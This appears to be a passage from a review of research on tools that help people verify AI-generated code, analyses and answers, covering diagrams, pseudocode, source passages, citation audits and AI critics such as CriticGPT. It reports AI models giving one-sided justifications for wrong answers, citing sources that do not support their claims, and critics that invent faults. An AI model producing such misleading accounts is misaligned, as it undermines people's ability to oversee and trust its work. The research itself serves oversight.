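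Unlike most comments, AutoSD's record contains values from an actual run. A participant who doubts the account can compare it with what the program did, which is the kind of check Fok and Weld argue for. More than 90% of the students agreed that the values made them trust the explanations more, but only one of the six professionals was satisfied. The professionals wanted explanations that connected the fix to the specification or to the purpose of the software. They said that without that connection they would have to verify the explanation rigorously, and even then it would be of limited value.

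## Diagrams, step-by-step breakdowns and editable pseudocode

Some aids replace the code on the screen instead of adding comments beside it. They show, for example, a diagram of the program's parts or a list of steps in plain language, so that people can see how the program fits together without working it out line by line.

How far users can rely on a diagram, a list of steps or pseudocode depends on how the tool produces it. A program can derive it from the code by fixed rules, much as a compiler translates source code. The result then matches the code as long as the rules are correct and cover everything in it. A version written by a language model can be wrong in the same ways as a generated comment. Many tools combine the two methods.

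| Aid | What fixed rules derive | What a model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Call graph | The functions, and which of them call which | Nothing |
| Model-written architecture diagram | At most the layout | The parts, their descriptions and the arrows |
| Pseudocode translated from code | The steps on the screen | The code behind them |
| Analysis with editable assumptions | Statistics about the data, and runtime values | The assumptions, the plan and the code |

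### Diagrams of a whole project

*Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) describes CodeGraph, an open-source tool that works entirely by fixed rules. It parses a project's source code and records where each function is defined, which functions call which others, and which tests cover them. When an agent edits a file, CodeGraph updates the record. Coding agents use the record to search a project, but it could also be used to draw a diagram for people. An arrow in that diagram would mean that the code contains the call, although fixed rules can miss calls that a program chooses only while running.

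Such a diagram of a large project may contain thousands of functions whose names mean little to someone who didn't write the code. A model can group them into a few parts with plain names, but the grouping or the arrows may be wrong. In *LLM-based Automated Architecture View Generation* (2026), three models drew well-formed diagrams for most of 340 software projects, but the diagrams were often incomplete or inconsistent. A general-purpose coding agent failed on clarity in 71.8% of cases and tended to draw far too many small components. Developers in *CIAO* (2026) rated model-written architecture documents accurate overall but reported a truncated class diagram and arrows that should not exist.

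*Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri et al., 2026) tested whether a model-written diagram helps developers understand a project while an agent is building it. The editor shows the diagram beside the chat. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the project's files, divides the project into at most eight modules by function, describes each module, and joins them with arrows labelled "feeds into" or "drives". A module blinks while the agent works on its files. Claude also assigns the files to modules, so a mistake there would make the wrong module blink.

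Sixteen developers used the agent to extend a copy of Python-Markdown, a program that converts lightly marked-up text into web pages. Half had the graph and half had only the chat. In three tasks, each building on the last, the agent added numbered callout boxes, turned them into panels, and merged the panels with the table of contents. All the code passed the automated tests. The developers then answered questions about the project with the graph or chat still open, but without the agent's help.

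| | Graph (8 people) | Chat only (8 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Median score on the features they had built (of 16) | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Group's points for relationships between parts | 37 | 27 |
| Group's points for exact locations in the code | 7 | 17 |
| Median slowdown after the first task (minutes) | 0.4 | 4.5 |

Each group earned 44 of a possible 128 points, about a third, on features its members had just used AI to build. Chou and colleagues compared the groups using Cliff's delta. Across all possible pairs of one graph user and one chat user, this is the share in which the graph user scored higher minus the share in which the graph user scored lower. For the main score it was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.49 to 0.53, so a sizeable effect in either direction remains possible.

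The graph users did better on questions about relationships and worse on questions about locations, plausibly because the graph displays relationships and hides the code. But the intervals for these differences also include zero, and participants may have read some answers off the graph's arrows. A language model marked the answers, and no human marked them independently. The clearest difference is in the slowdown, but Chou and colleagues had not planned that comparison and treat it as a candidate for further study.

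The study did not measure whether the graph helps people catch errors. Participants wanted tests and line-by-line lists of changes for catching errors, and all eight graph users admitted accepting some changes without really checking them. People in both groups pasted the task description into the chat, so they could finish without understanding the project. Chou and colleagues say their first change would be to use tasks that are harder to complete this way.

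Even an accurate diagram of modules leaves out most of a program's behaviour. The two-letter function from the earlier sections might be part of a box labelled "finds common sequences", which would look the same before and after someone fixed how the function handles ties.

### Pseudocode translated back from the code

Pseudocode describes a program's steps in something close to ordinary language. *What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) presents an Excel add-in that derives pseudocode from generated Python by fixed rules and lets the user edit it. The method, called grounded abstraction matching, is mainly meant to teach people how to phrase requests by showing them a wording that should produce the same program again.

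In their example, a journalist has a spreadsheet of astronauts, with each person's total hours in space and a list of missions separated by commas. She types "calculate average mission length". Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, produces a program that amounts to this line, which she never sees:

```python
df["Mission Length"] = df["Space Flight (hr)"] / df["Missions"].str.count("STS")
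```

The add-in runs the code, puts the results in a new column and displays two steps. The first creates the "Mission Length" column. The second divides each astronaut's hours in space by the number of times "STS" appears in their list of missions.

"STS" is the prefix for space shuttle missions, so the program leaves out all the others. Astronauts who never flew on a shuttle get an empty cell because the program divides by zero, and these gaps make the journalist suspicious. Joseph Acaba spent 3,307 hours in space on one shuttle mission and one Soyuz mission, an average of 1,653.5 hours per mission. The program counts only the shuttle mission and returns 3,307, an error that is harder to see because the number isn't obviously wrong. Anyone who knows that some missions have other names can find the cause of both errors in the second step.

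The journalist changes that step to count the commas in "Missions" and add one. The add-in joins the edited steps into a new request, Codex writes new code, and the add-in translates the new code back into steps.

The add-in uses fixed rules to translate code into steps, but it relies on Codex to translate steps back into code. Liu and colleagues tested the second translation by sending unedited steps back to Codex. The new code gave the same output as the original about 85% of the time. Users have some protection against differences in output because the add-in translates the new code into steps, which they can compare with their own.

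The translator first parses the code and works out what type of data each part handles. It needs the types because similar notation can mean different things. For example, `df["Missions"]` selects a column, while `df["Missions"].str[0]` takes the first character of each entry. It then converts the code to a small set of table operations and fills in a ready-made phrase for each. It also adjusts list positions, because Python counts from zero and most people count from one. The rules cover only common operations, and in the user study they failed on 13 of 159 requests.

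A translation by fixed rules can be true but leave out details, like Ivie's short labels. For example, a fixed phrase for `max` would mention ties only if whoever wrote the rules had thought of them.

Liu and colleagues gave the add-in to 12 spreadsheet users, while another 12 used a version with general advice on writing requests. The group with the translated steps took almost five minutes longer on average, but neither this difference nor the difference in the number of attempts was significant. Since everyone completed all three tasks successfully, the experiment can't show whether the steps help people avoid accepting wrong results.

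The recordings do show how the steps helped people find faults. In a task that asked how many Super Bowls New Orleans had won, one participant got a wrong number and saw from the steps that the program had searched the "Host City" column instead of "Winner". In another task, houses had to meet three criteria, and the model often applied only one or two. People with the translated steps were more likely to recognise this as a partial answer and build on it, while those without them more often discarded it.

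### Assumptions that users can change before the code runs

Translated pseudocode appears only after the model has chosen a method. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* aims to show users that choice earlier. The work followed a study of 15 people analysing data with ChatGPT, in which 36 of their 301 prompts corrected an assumption the AI had made.

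They built two tools. Phasewise divides the whole task into assumptions, a plan and code, and the user can edit each before going on to the next. For the astronaut request, it might work like this:

1. Under the column "Missions", the model lists the assumption that every mission begins with "STS". The journalist changes this to "missions are separated by commas".
2. The model writes a plan, which is to count the missions for each astronaut and then divide the hours by that count. She can add, remove or reword steps.
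3. The model writes the code and the tool runs it. She can inspect the result and the variables, and edit the code.

The other tool, Stepwise, takes one part of the task at a time. It would first show the assumptions and code for counting missions. If she missed the false assumption, she could still see from the counts that Acaba has one mission instead of two, and correct the error before the program divides anything.

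GPT-4 Turbo writes the assumptions, the plan and the code, so an assumption describes only what the code is supposed to do. The model also sometimes appeared to ignore changes that users had made. Neither tool updates the assumptions when the user edits the code, so the two may no longer match. The column statistics and variable values are safer to rely on because the tools compute them from the data or by running the code. One participant learned from the column statistics that a table of Korean dramas listed "Unknown" as a genre, which the program would otherwise have counted as a real one.

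Eighteen people who regularly analysed data in Python tried both tools and a chat version, with two tasks on each. The researchers had prepared the tasks so that the AI never solved them on its own, and each task had two faults to correct. Although participants knew that their job was to find mistakes, in 31 of the 108 attempts they said they had finished when a fault remained.

| | Chat | Phasewise | Stepwise |
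|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Hints needed because a fault remained | 13 | 10 | 8 |

Results were better with the new tools, but the differences could easily be due to chance (*p* = .606). Participants did report feeling significantly more in control with both tools and finding verification significantly easier. One participant said that the fixed assumptions in the chat version had made them "just go with it as opposed to being critical". Another felt less need to validate the result in Stepwise because they had inspected every step. That is reasonable if the inspection was careful, but the ratings don't measure that.

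When users changed an early assumption, the tools regenerated everything after it and discarded any edits users had made there. Some participants noticed this and avoided corrections they would otherwise have made.

### Marketing and sales professionals as checkers

These participants could read Python, whereas *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) tested people who knew the subject of the analysis but had never worked in programming or data science. In its first survey, ten professionals in marketing, sales or business development judged eight flawed AI analyses of data from a hypothetical television company.

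The model Llama 3.1 70B wrote and ran the code, then explained its methods and results in plain language and defined the technical terms. Participants saw only the explanation. The researchers had checked it against the code and corrected it where necessary, so any flaws that participants missed were not due to errors in the explanation.

The researchers also tried to make participants sceptical. A highlighted note with every task warned that the AI often made mistakes, some of them hard to notice. Participants had to restate the method in their own words before listing its shortcomings, and the three who did best received a $6 bonus on top of the basic $8.

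The ten participants still caught none of the flaws consistently, and each missed some that could lead to bad business decisions. The study gives results for individual flaws instead of an overall error detection rate.

| Request | Flaw in the analysis | Who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Find the best price between $800 and $1,200 | It tried only $1,000 | 5 of 10 |
| Explain sudden peaks in sales | It ignored holidays | A minority |
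| Adjust advertising and other factors to maximise sales | It considered only levels the company had already tried | Nobody |

Spotting these flaws doesn't require knowledge of statistics. Marketing professionals know that holidays affect sales and that a company can spend more on advertising than ever before. They also had some grasp of the technical material, since most of the valid flaws they listed involved it.

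The researchers suspected that readers overlooked the AI's decisions in long paragraphs, or accepted them because no alternative came to mind. In a second survey, 18 new participants saw explanations divided into steps with headings. Half of each person's explanations also listed two alternatives for every step, such as a different measure of prediction error.

The steps helped most with the price flaw. Eight of nine people found it when they saw the steps alone, compared with five of ten in the first survey. With groups this small, a difference at least this large would occur about 14% of the time if the format had no effect. The second survey also used newly generated analyses, so the format was not the only change. When the explanation also included alternatives, only four of nine found the flaw.

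Across the eight tasks, people found more flaws with steps alone on three and more with alternatives on four. Most of the flaws they found with alternatives were unrelated to the alternatives shown. The researchers suggest that seeing other options may have made people think harder in general, but they describe this as early evidence.

### Why the steps were still hard to judge

The price flaw was easy to find because readers could compare the step with the request, which asked for a range of prices, and see that the step mentioned only one price. Dividing the explanation into steps also put the relevant sentence where people would notice it. Neither the request nor the explanation mentions holidays, so to find that flaw readers have to think of holidays themselves and then realise that the method ignores them. Participants generally noticed explicit mistakes more often than omissions.

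Other steps were clear but difficult to evaluate. One analysis compared two models for predicting sales and reported that the better one had a mean squared error of about 133,936,095. The explanation correctly defined this as the average squared difference between predicted and actual values. To judge whether the predictions are accurate, a reader also has to take the square root, about 11,573, and compare it with typical sales. One alternative in the second survey was a measure ranging from 0% to 100%, which would have been easier to interpret. But participants had to understand both measures to see the alternative as a criticism of the analysis.

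Many participants approved of the general approach without examining its details. Some misunderstood the method, including one who wanted to use more of the data for testing than for training. Others had little interest in it and asked for charts or recommendations. One objected that "we're just supposed to trust the results". Participants varied a lot in how well they judged the analyses, and neither professional experience nor time spent on a task explained the differences.

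The two surveys had only 28 participants, too few to estimate how often business users in general would miss such flaws. The study does show that an accurate, well-organised description may not be enough to reveal them, even to people who know the subject and expect mistakes.

### Accurate steps and hidden choices

Inala, Wang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Data Analysis in the Era of Generative AI* that charts can look correct yet rest on different analyses. In their example, a user asks for the trend in renewable electricity in the five countries with the highest carbon dioxide emissions. The request doesn't specify whether "highest" refers to one year or to the whole period from 2000 to 2020.

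The sample data has no 2020 emissions figure for the United States, so a program that ranks countries by their emissions in that year would normally leave out one of the world's largest emitters. The chart would still have five lines, and the step "select the five countries with the highest emissions in 2020" would still describe the code accurately. A tool can count missing values by fixed rules, and that count would give the user a reason to question the choice of year.

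Displaying such counts for every column, along with every assumption and intermediate result, would give people more to read. Participants found the amount of information in Phasewise significantly more overwhelming than in the chat version. Stepwise spreads the information out, but four participants disliked not knowing what the next step would be. Diagrams involve a similar compromise. Vibe-GUIDE's limit of eight modules keeps the graph readable, but each module has to leave out more as the project grows.

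Many participants in the Phasewise and Stepwise study wanted to see a result before they looked at assumptions, so the researchers suggest that a tool first attempt the whole task and then let users inspect and correct the steps. This saves effort when the result is obviously wrong, as with the empty cells in the astronaut table. But a figure that isn't obviously wrong, like Acaba's 3,307 hours, gives users little reason to open the steps.

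## Source passages for checking written answers

A user who doubts Acaba's 3,307 hours can recalculate the figure from the table, but most written answers contain nothing to recalculate or run. To check an AI system's summary of an article, a contract or a medical record, the user has to compare it with the source, which can take as long as reading the source.

### The comparison, step by step

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), researchers at the Australian science agency CSIRO, had a language model answer questions about news articles. One article was about the capercaillie, a threatened bird in Scotland whose nests predators raid. The model gave this as the main finding: leaving free carrion for the predators cut nest predation from 53% to 22% and raised the number of chicks per hen by 130%. Someone checking this answer thoroughly would go through four steps:

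1. Split the answer into claims that could be true or false separately. Here there are at least four: people left carrion for the predators, nest predation fell from 53% to 22%, chicks per hen rose by 130%, and the feeding caused both changes.
2. Find the passage in the source that bears on each claim.
3. Judge whether the passage supports the claim. A passage that gives both percentages without mentioning a cause would support the second claim but not the fourth.
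4. Look for anything important that the answer left out.

The first step, splitting an answer into claims, is difficult. In *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026) point out that there is no obvious size for a single claim, and that a claim can lose necessary context when it is taken out of a sentence. For example, if "the number of chicks per hen rose by 130%" is shortened to "the number of chicks rose by 130%", the claim would be false if the number of hens fell.

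The last step is the easiest to forget. The same article lists predators and shifts in spring weather among the threats to the bird. An answer that named only predators would pass the first three steps, because the article supports everything in it. To notice the omission, the checker has to read parts of the article that the answer doesn't draw on.

AI systems offer three main aids for checking an answer against its source. With a link to the whole document, the reader does all four steps. A retrieved passage replaces the second step by showing the text that seems most relevant. A model's explanation of why the source supports the answer replaces the third step as well, so the reader gets a judgement along with, or instead of, the evidence.

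### Whole article, passages or explanation

Irons and colleagues compared the three aids in an experiment with 162 people recruited online in the United States. Each participant checked 15 answers, five for each of three articles about threatened animals. The five answers covered the location of the study, the digital technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions.

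The model's original answers were all correct, so the researchers also had it write plausible wrong ones. They edited these to match the correct answers in format and detail. In the wrong version of the capercaillie finding, breeding success rose 35% and predator sightings fell 70%. On average, 30% of the answers participants saw were wrong.

One group of 54 could open and search the whole article, and the other two groups could not. The second group saw the three paragraphs that ranked highest on BM25, a standard search formula that scores a text by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. The query was the field name and the AI's answer. The third group saw an explanation by a language model.

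| | Whole article | Three passages | Model explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time per correct judgement (seconds) | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers rejected (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Correct answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

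The two calculated rows follow from the rows above them. If $d$ is the error detection rate and $a$ is the share of correct answers accepted, then overall accuracy is $0.7a + 0.3d$ and the share of all answers accepted is $0.7a + 0.3(1-d)$. Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$\text{accuracy} - \text{acceptance} = 0.3\,(2d-1).$$

The difference for the explanation group is −5.7 percentage points, so $d$ is about 0.41. The figures are approximate because the 30% is an average.

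Passages and explanations both saved a significant amount of time, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = .08). But people with explanations caught far fewer of the wrong answers than either of the other groups (a highly significant difference). This doesn't show up in overall accuracy because they also accepted nearly all the correct answers. They were about as confident in their judgements as everyone else.

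People judged answers about as accurately with source passages as with the whole article, and they took 28% less time. However, they rejected more correct answers when they had only the passages. Irons and colleagues suggest that participants preferred to reject an answer when the three paragraphs didn't contain enough to confirm it. If a curator goes back to the article after rejecting a correct answer, the mistake only takes a few extra minutes, but if they delete the answer, they lose good data.

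The three groups were about equally accurate on locations and technologies, which are short and usually appear in one place. People with the whole article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations on threats, findings and recommendations, which the model had to compile or summarise. They were also more accurate than people with passages on these answers, but that difference could be due to chance (*p* = .08 after correction). These comparisons were exploratory, but they fit the fourth step above, since three paragraphs may not show what a summary has left out.

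The experiment measures how the aids affect people who open them. Irons and colleagues excluded an article from a participant's results if the participant had barely used the supporting material, and replaced anyone who had barely used it on two or more articles. The participants also had no stake in the data. Professional curators might look harder and be less inclined to accept an explanation.

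### A justification presented as a check

The researchers told the explanation group that "a different AI will check the answer". But the explanations came from GPT-OSS 20B, the same model that had written the answers, and the researchers had prompted it to justify why each answer was appropriate. It still explained why some wrong answers were incorrect, and the researchers left those explanations in. In the other cases, participants read a one-sided argument that they had reason to take for an independent opinion.

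An older experiment suggests that the prompt only partly explains the missed errors. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 people judge whether claims were true, with 16 people in each of five conditions. The claims came from a game in which players write statements based on Wikipedia to fool each other. For the explanation condition, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 ten retrieved paragraphs and asked it neutrally whether the claim was true. GPT-3.5 gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

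| What people saw | Judged rightly when the AI's verdict was right | Judged rightly when the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Ten retrieved paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation with a verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |

People who read a wrong explanation did worse than people who had no help, even though nobody had told the model which side to take. Asking the model for a justification probably produces more explanations that defend wrong answers, but readers tend to follow such explanations whatever the prompt was.

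In the study by Si and colleagues, people were almost equally accurate overall with explanations (74%) and retrieved paragraphs (73%), but they took one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half with paragraphs. Irons and colleagues found a smaller difference in time, perhaps because their participants had three paragraphs to read instead of ten. Retrieval can also miss evidence. Si and colleagues' ten paragraphs contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims, and people were much less accurate on the others.

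### Arguing both sides

In another condition, people saw two arguments from the model side by side, one that the claim was true and one that it was false. This raised their accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims where the single explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where the single explanation was right. Both changes were statistically significant.

Which format gives more right judgements therefore depends on how often the single explanation is right. Calling that share $q$, the two formats are equal when

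$$0.87q + 0.35(1-q) = 0.73q + 0.56(1-q),$$

which gives $q = 0.6$. With a model that is right more than 60% of the time, people would make more correct judgements overall with the single explanation. Someone who considers a missed error much worse than a false alarm could still prefer both sides.

The two-sided format fails when the model argues well for something false. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in wins among baseball managers. The supporting argument repeated the invented ranking, while the opposing one gave the correct rank, fifth, and a reader who doesn't follow baseball has no way to choose between them. Sometimes the weaker argument is visibly flawed, as when the model disputed the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons by saying that it has 14. But in about 42% of the comments people wrote about their decisions, they said they had simply chosen the more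 convincing side.

It is uncertain whether two-sided explanations would have helped participants in the study by Irons and colleagues, who propose testing this. The participants would probably have caught more wrong answers but also rejected more correct ones. The two-sided condition also left out the AI's verdict, so part of the benefit may have come from people having no verdict to follow. A data extraction tool always shows the AI's answer. Newer models may also produce more persuasive arguments for false statements than GPT-3.5 did, or refuse more often to produce them.

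### Keeping the evidence within reach

Many chatbots add links to their answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested such links on 308 people. Participants saw an AI system's response to a difficult question with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water, and then gave their own answer. They agreed with 78% of the wrong responses that had neither links nor an explanation, 68% of those with links alone, and 83% of those with an explanation alone.

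When participants had links, they opened one only about a quarter of the time. When the AI was wrong, those who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open any. Some of this difference may be because more careful participants were more likely to click. Even after opening a source, people accepted nearly two thirds of the wrong responses, although most of the sources were accurate and relevant.

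A reader who follows a link still has to find the right sentence on the page. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) therefore put two short evidence documents next to an AI's verdict on a claim, and participants could open either with one click. Of the 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for all eight claims. Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong.

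Participants could either use the verdict or "do more research", which is an easier choice than declaring it false, so the 36% isn't directly comparable with the results of Irons and colleagues. All participants had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence reduced over-reliance.

Some participants also saw an explanation that quoted the evidence and related it to the verdict or to the AI's certainty. They were not significantly more likely to use a wrong verdict than participants who saw no explanation, but fewer of them opened all of the evidence (55% to 57%, compared with 83%).

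An explanation may do less harm when readers can compare it with the source, as Fok and Weld's argument about verifiability would predict, but the evidence is mixed. Si and colleagues found that when the explanation was wrong, people who saw it together with source paragraphs judged 43% of claims correctly, compared with 54% for people who saw only the paragraphs. That difference is uncertain because each group had only 16 people.

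### What the citations turn out to contain

In these experiments, the researchers chose or checked the sources. Users of real systems don't know whether a source exists, supports the answer or is any good.

Invented references are mainly a problem when a model writes them from memory. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) had four models write references without a search engine and looked up all 17,443 in two scholarly databases. The databases confirmed no more than 47.5% of any model's references. The lookup may have missed many real works, but a check of 100 references suggested that a substantial share of the unconfirmed ones were invented. The models included GPT-4o and two small open ones, so the rates may not apply to current systems.

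Systems that search the web nearly always link to real pages, but those pages often don't support the claims that cite them. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports, then compared each cited claim with the linked page. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. As the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

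A claim can be true even if the cited page doesn't support it. The audit may also have been too strict, because it applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it and counted uncertain cases as failures. A language model made the judgements, and the researchers calibrated them by reviewing 50 to 100 by hand.

*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a larger audit, found similar problems. It put 11,200 real questions from online forums to ten models with web search and examined 761,495 citations. It rated how faithfully each sentence reflected its source on a five-point scale rather than with a yes or no, and 30.6% of the citations scored 1 or 2. Most citations were either fully supported or not supported at all. A language model did the rating here too, but its agreement with human judges was substantial.

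Seo and colleagues also rated whether the type of source suited the question, and found that 27.1% of citations were to unsuitable sources, such as a personal blog for a medical question. Models that did well on one measure did not always do well on the other. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources 8.0% of the time but misrepresented its sources in 42.3% of citations, while Claude Haiku's figures were 30.1% and 12.3%.

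Readers can compare a retrieved passage with the answer to see whether the answer misrepresents its source. The passage doesn't reveal that a source is unsuitable, and may even make a poor source, such as a blog, look better by removing its name and design. Warren and colleagues deliberately left out the names of their sources. Participants complained about this and tried to judge a document's reliability by its style, and some gave it more credit if it contained statistics.

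### Quotation, paraphrase and inference

A source can support an answer in several different ways, and Sarkar and colleagues propose that AI systems label them. In their example, a quarterly report from the fictional company Acme states, "Total revenue reached $847.2 million". A user might ask for the revenue in the second quarter of 2025, or ask whether Acme is doing well. The last answer below is invented.

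| Kind of support | Answer | What the reader still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | "$847.2 million" | That the figure is in the report and refers to the right quarter |
| Paraphrase | "Revenue in Q2 2025 was US$847.2 million" | That the user's "revenue" means the report's "total revenue" |
| Inference | "Yes, Acme is doing well" | Which figures count as doing well, and whether the report contains others that point the other way |

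A conventional check could pass all three answers. A reader can confirm the quotation in seconds, but the inference depends on a standard that the report doesn't state, since a company can have high revenue and still lose money. Labels would show readers with limited time which answers need the most scrutiny.

Such labels would help readers both understand an answer and check it, because they show what the system did with the source as well as where the source is. A retrieved passage mainly helps with checking. Readers can compare its wording with the answer's, but three paragraphs may give little idea of what the whole study was about. The whole article can help with both, for anyone who has time to read it. A model's explanation may make an answer easier to understand, but many participants in these experiments evidently treated it as a check on the answer. None of the experiments tested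 what participants had understood.

Sarkar and colleagues have not yet settled on a list of labels for their proposal or tested whether the labels help readers. The results of Irons and colleagues give the proposal some indirect support, since the aids made the most difference for answers that the model had compiled or summarised. A program can confirm a quotation by searching for the exact words, but it would need a language model to tell a paraphrase from an inference, and that model could be wrong.

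The categories also overlap. If a text states that a cat sat on a mat, the answer that an animal sat on it relies on the unstated premise that cats are animals. Almost every inference relies on a premise like this, so flagging them all would make the important ones hard to find. It is also unclear how to label an answer that draws on several passages, especially when some of them contradict each other.

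## Using a second AI as the checker

A language model can look for faults in another model's program, summary or mathematical solution. Researchers call such a model a critic. It receives the request and the output and returns a list of alleged faults, often quoting the relevant passage for each. A person then decides which faults are real, or software checks them, for example by running a test that would expose them.

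*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asks ChatGPT for a Python function that opens files only inside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's path begins with "/safedir". A second AI, the critic, quotes this line and warns that directories with similar names could get past the check. The user can confirm this in seconds, because "/safedir2/notes.txt" also begins with "/safedir".

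### Missed faults and invented ones

A critic can miss a real fault or report one that doesn't exist. Its detection rate is the share of faulty outputs that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged outputs that are really faulty. Let $w$ be the share of outputs that are wrong, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the share of correct outputs that the critic flags by mistake. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{wd}{wd + (1-w)f}.$$

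Suppose a critic flags 80% of faulty programs and 10% of correct ones. The table shows what happens when it checks 1,000 programs.

| Faulty programs | Faulty and flagged | Correct but flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |

The critic is equally good in every row, but a larger share of its warnings are false as the programs improve. It still saves work in the last row, where the user examines only 107 programs to find eight of the ten faults. But a user who has just dismissed a dozen false warnings may dismiss the next one without checking the program.

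Some AI critics produce warnings even when nothing is wrong. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025) describes a trial at the telecommunications company in which the prompt told the model to "include only things to improve". The company's experts complained that some of the reviews were irrelevant or completely wrong.

### Early experiments with critics

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to criticise summaries of stories and articles. Paid annotators looked for as many faults as they could in each summary, either alone or with up to eight criticisms from the model, which they could adopt with a click. With the model's help, annotators reported about 50% more faults in roughly the same time.

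More reported faults could mean that people had accepted bad criticisms. To test this, the researchers had some annotators write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Other annotators found that flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. The summary writers judged 71% of the criticisms made with help valid, and 73% of those made without it, so the extra criticisms were about as good as the rest. But every summary in this test had a flaw, so it doesn't show how often the model would lead people to find fault with a sound one.

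The largest models also seemed to recognise more flaws than they could point out. This limits how much a critic can help a person, who needs to know what the flaw is, not just that there is one.

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model that critiques code, mainly on planted bugs. Annotators inserted a subtle bug into a program ChatGPT had written, described the bug, and then ranked several critiques of the altered program. The researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT. It caught substantially more planted bugs than experienced contractors did, even though the contractors could run the code and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program.

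The researchers also compared people alone, the critic alone and both together on naturally occurring bugs in ChatGPT's code. When working with the critic, contractors started from its comments and could delete, edit or add to them.

| | Coverage of serious problems | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | About the same as both together | Most |
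| Both together | Higher than people alone | In between |

People contributed mainly by removing the AI checker's false or petty complaints, and less often by adding comments of their own. Most of the programs were short, and all of them contained a bug that someone had already caught.

A critic that makes more claims catches more bugs but also invents more. CriticGPT generates 28 candidate criticisms and picks the one with the highest value of

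$$\text{quality score} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticised},$$

where a second model, trained on the annotators' rankings, supplies the quality score. Raising $\lambda$ favours longer criticisms, which miss less and invent more. McAleese and colleagues say they do not know the best balance.

They also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that an annotator had rated flawless, most of it not code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a second annotator reviewed the answer along with the criticism, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem seriously lowered the answer's rating. Without criticisms, second annotators rated such answers that poorly only 6% of the time. CriticGPT found faults that people had missed, but about three quarters of the problems it flagged were not confirmed as serious, a share similar to that in the third row of the precision table.

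### What current reviewers find

Software teams normally have a colleague review each proposed change before it enters the project, and many now have an AI system review it too. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (Cihan, 2025) found that when judging whether AI-written code was correct, GPT-4o was right 68.5% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash 63.9%. These overall accuracies don't distinguish missed faults from false alarms.

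Newer systems are much better at finding bugs. For *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. AI agents reviewed each change without being told about the bug, and could explore the project and run its code. Claude Opus 5 identified 71.9% of the bugs in its five highest-ranked comments, at a cost of about $3 per change. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, identified 47.7%.

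This is a detection rate, and the study does not report precision. Opus 5 made about six comments per change, while the benchmark has one known bug per change. The other comments could be about real but unrecorded bugs, matters of taste, or problems that don't exist.

The agents' performance fell by up to 25.5% on two large private projects at one company, where more of the bugs could not be seen in the changed lines alone. The agents usually looked in the right place but often missed the bug. Across the open-source runs, they opened the faulty file 95.6% of the time, commented on it 80.2% of the time and correctly identified the bug 56.2% of the time. Only 8% of their steps involved running code.

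Every model approved a faulty condition in one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, because a comment in the code and the description of the change both stated what the condition was meant to do. The false comment about ties in the two-letter function could mislead a critic in the same way.

Yang and colleagues also estimate that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. This is a calculation rather than an experiment. Human reviewers had found half of the bugs before the change entered the project, and other people found the rest later. Opus 5 caught 64.2% of the later ones, so together they caught

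$$\frac{100\% + 64.2\%}{2} = 82.1\%.$$

The calculation assumes that people would still find everything they found without the agent, and that they would accept all its correct comments.

### Comments that developers act on

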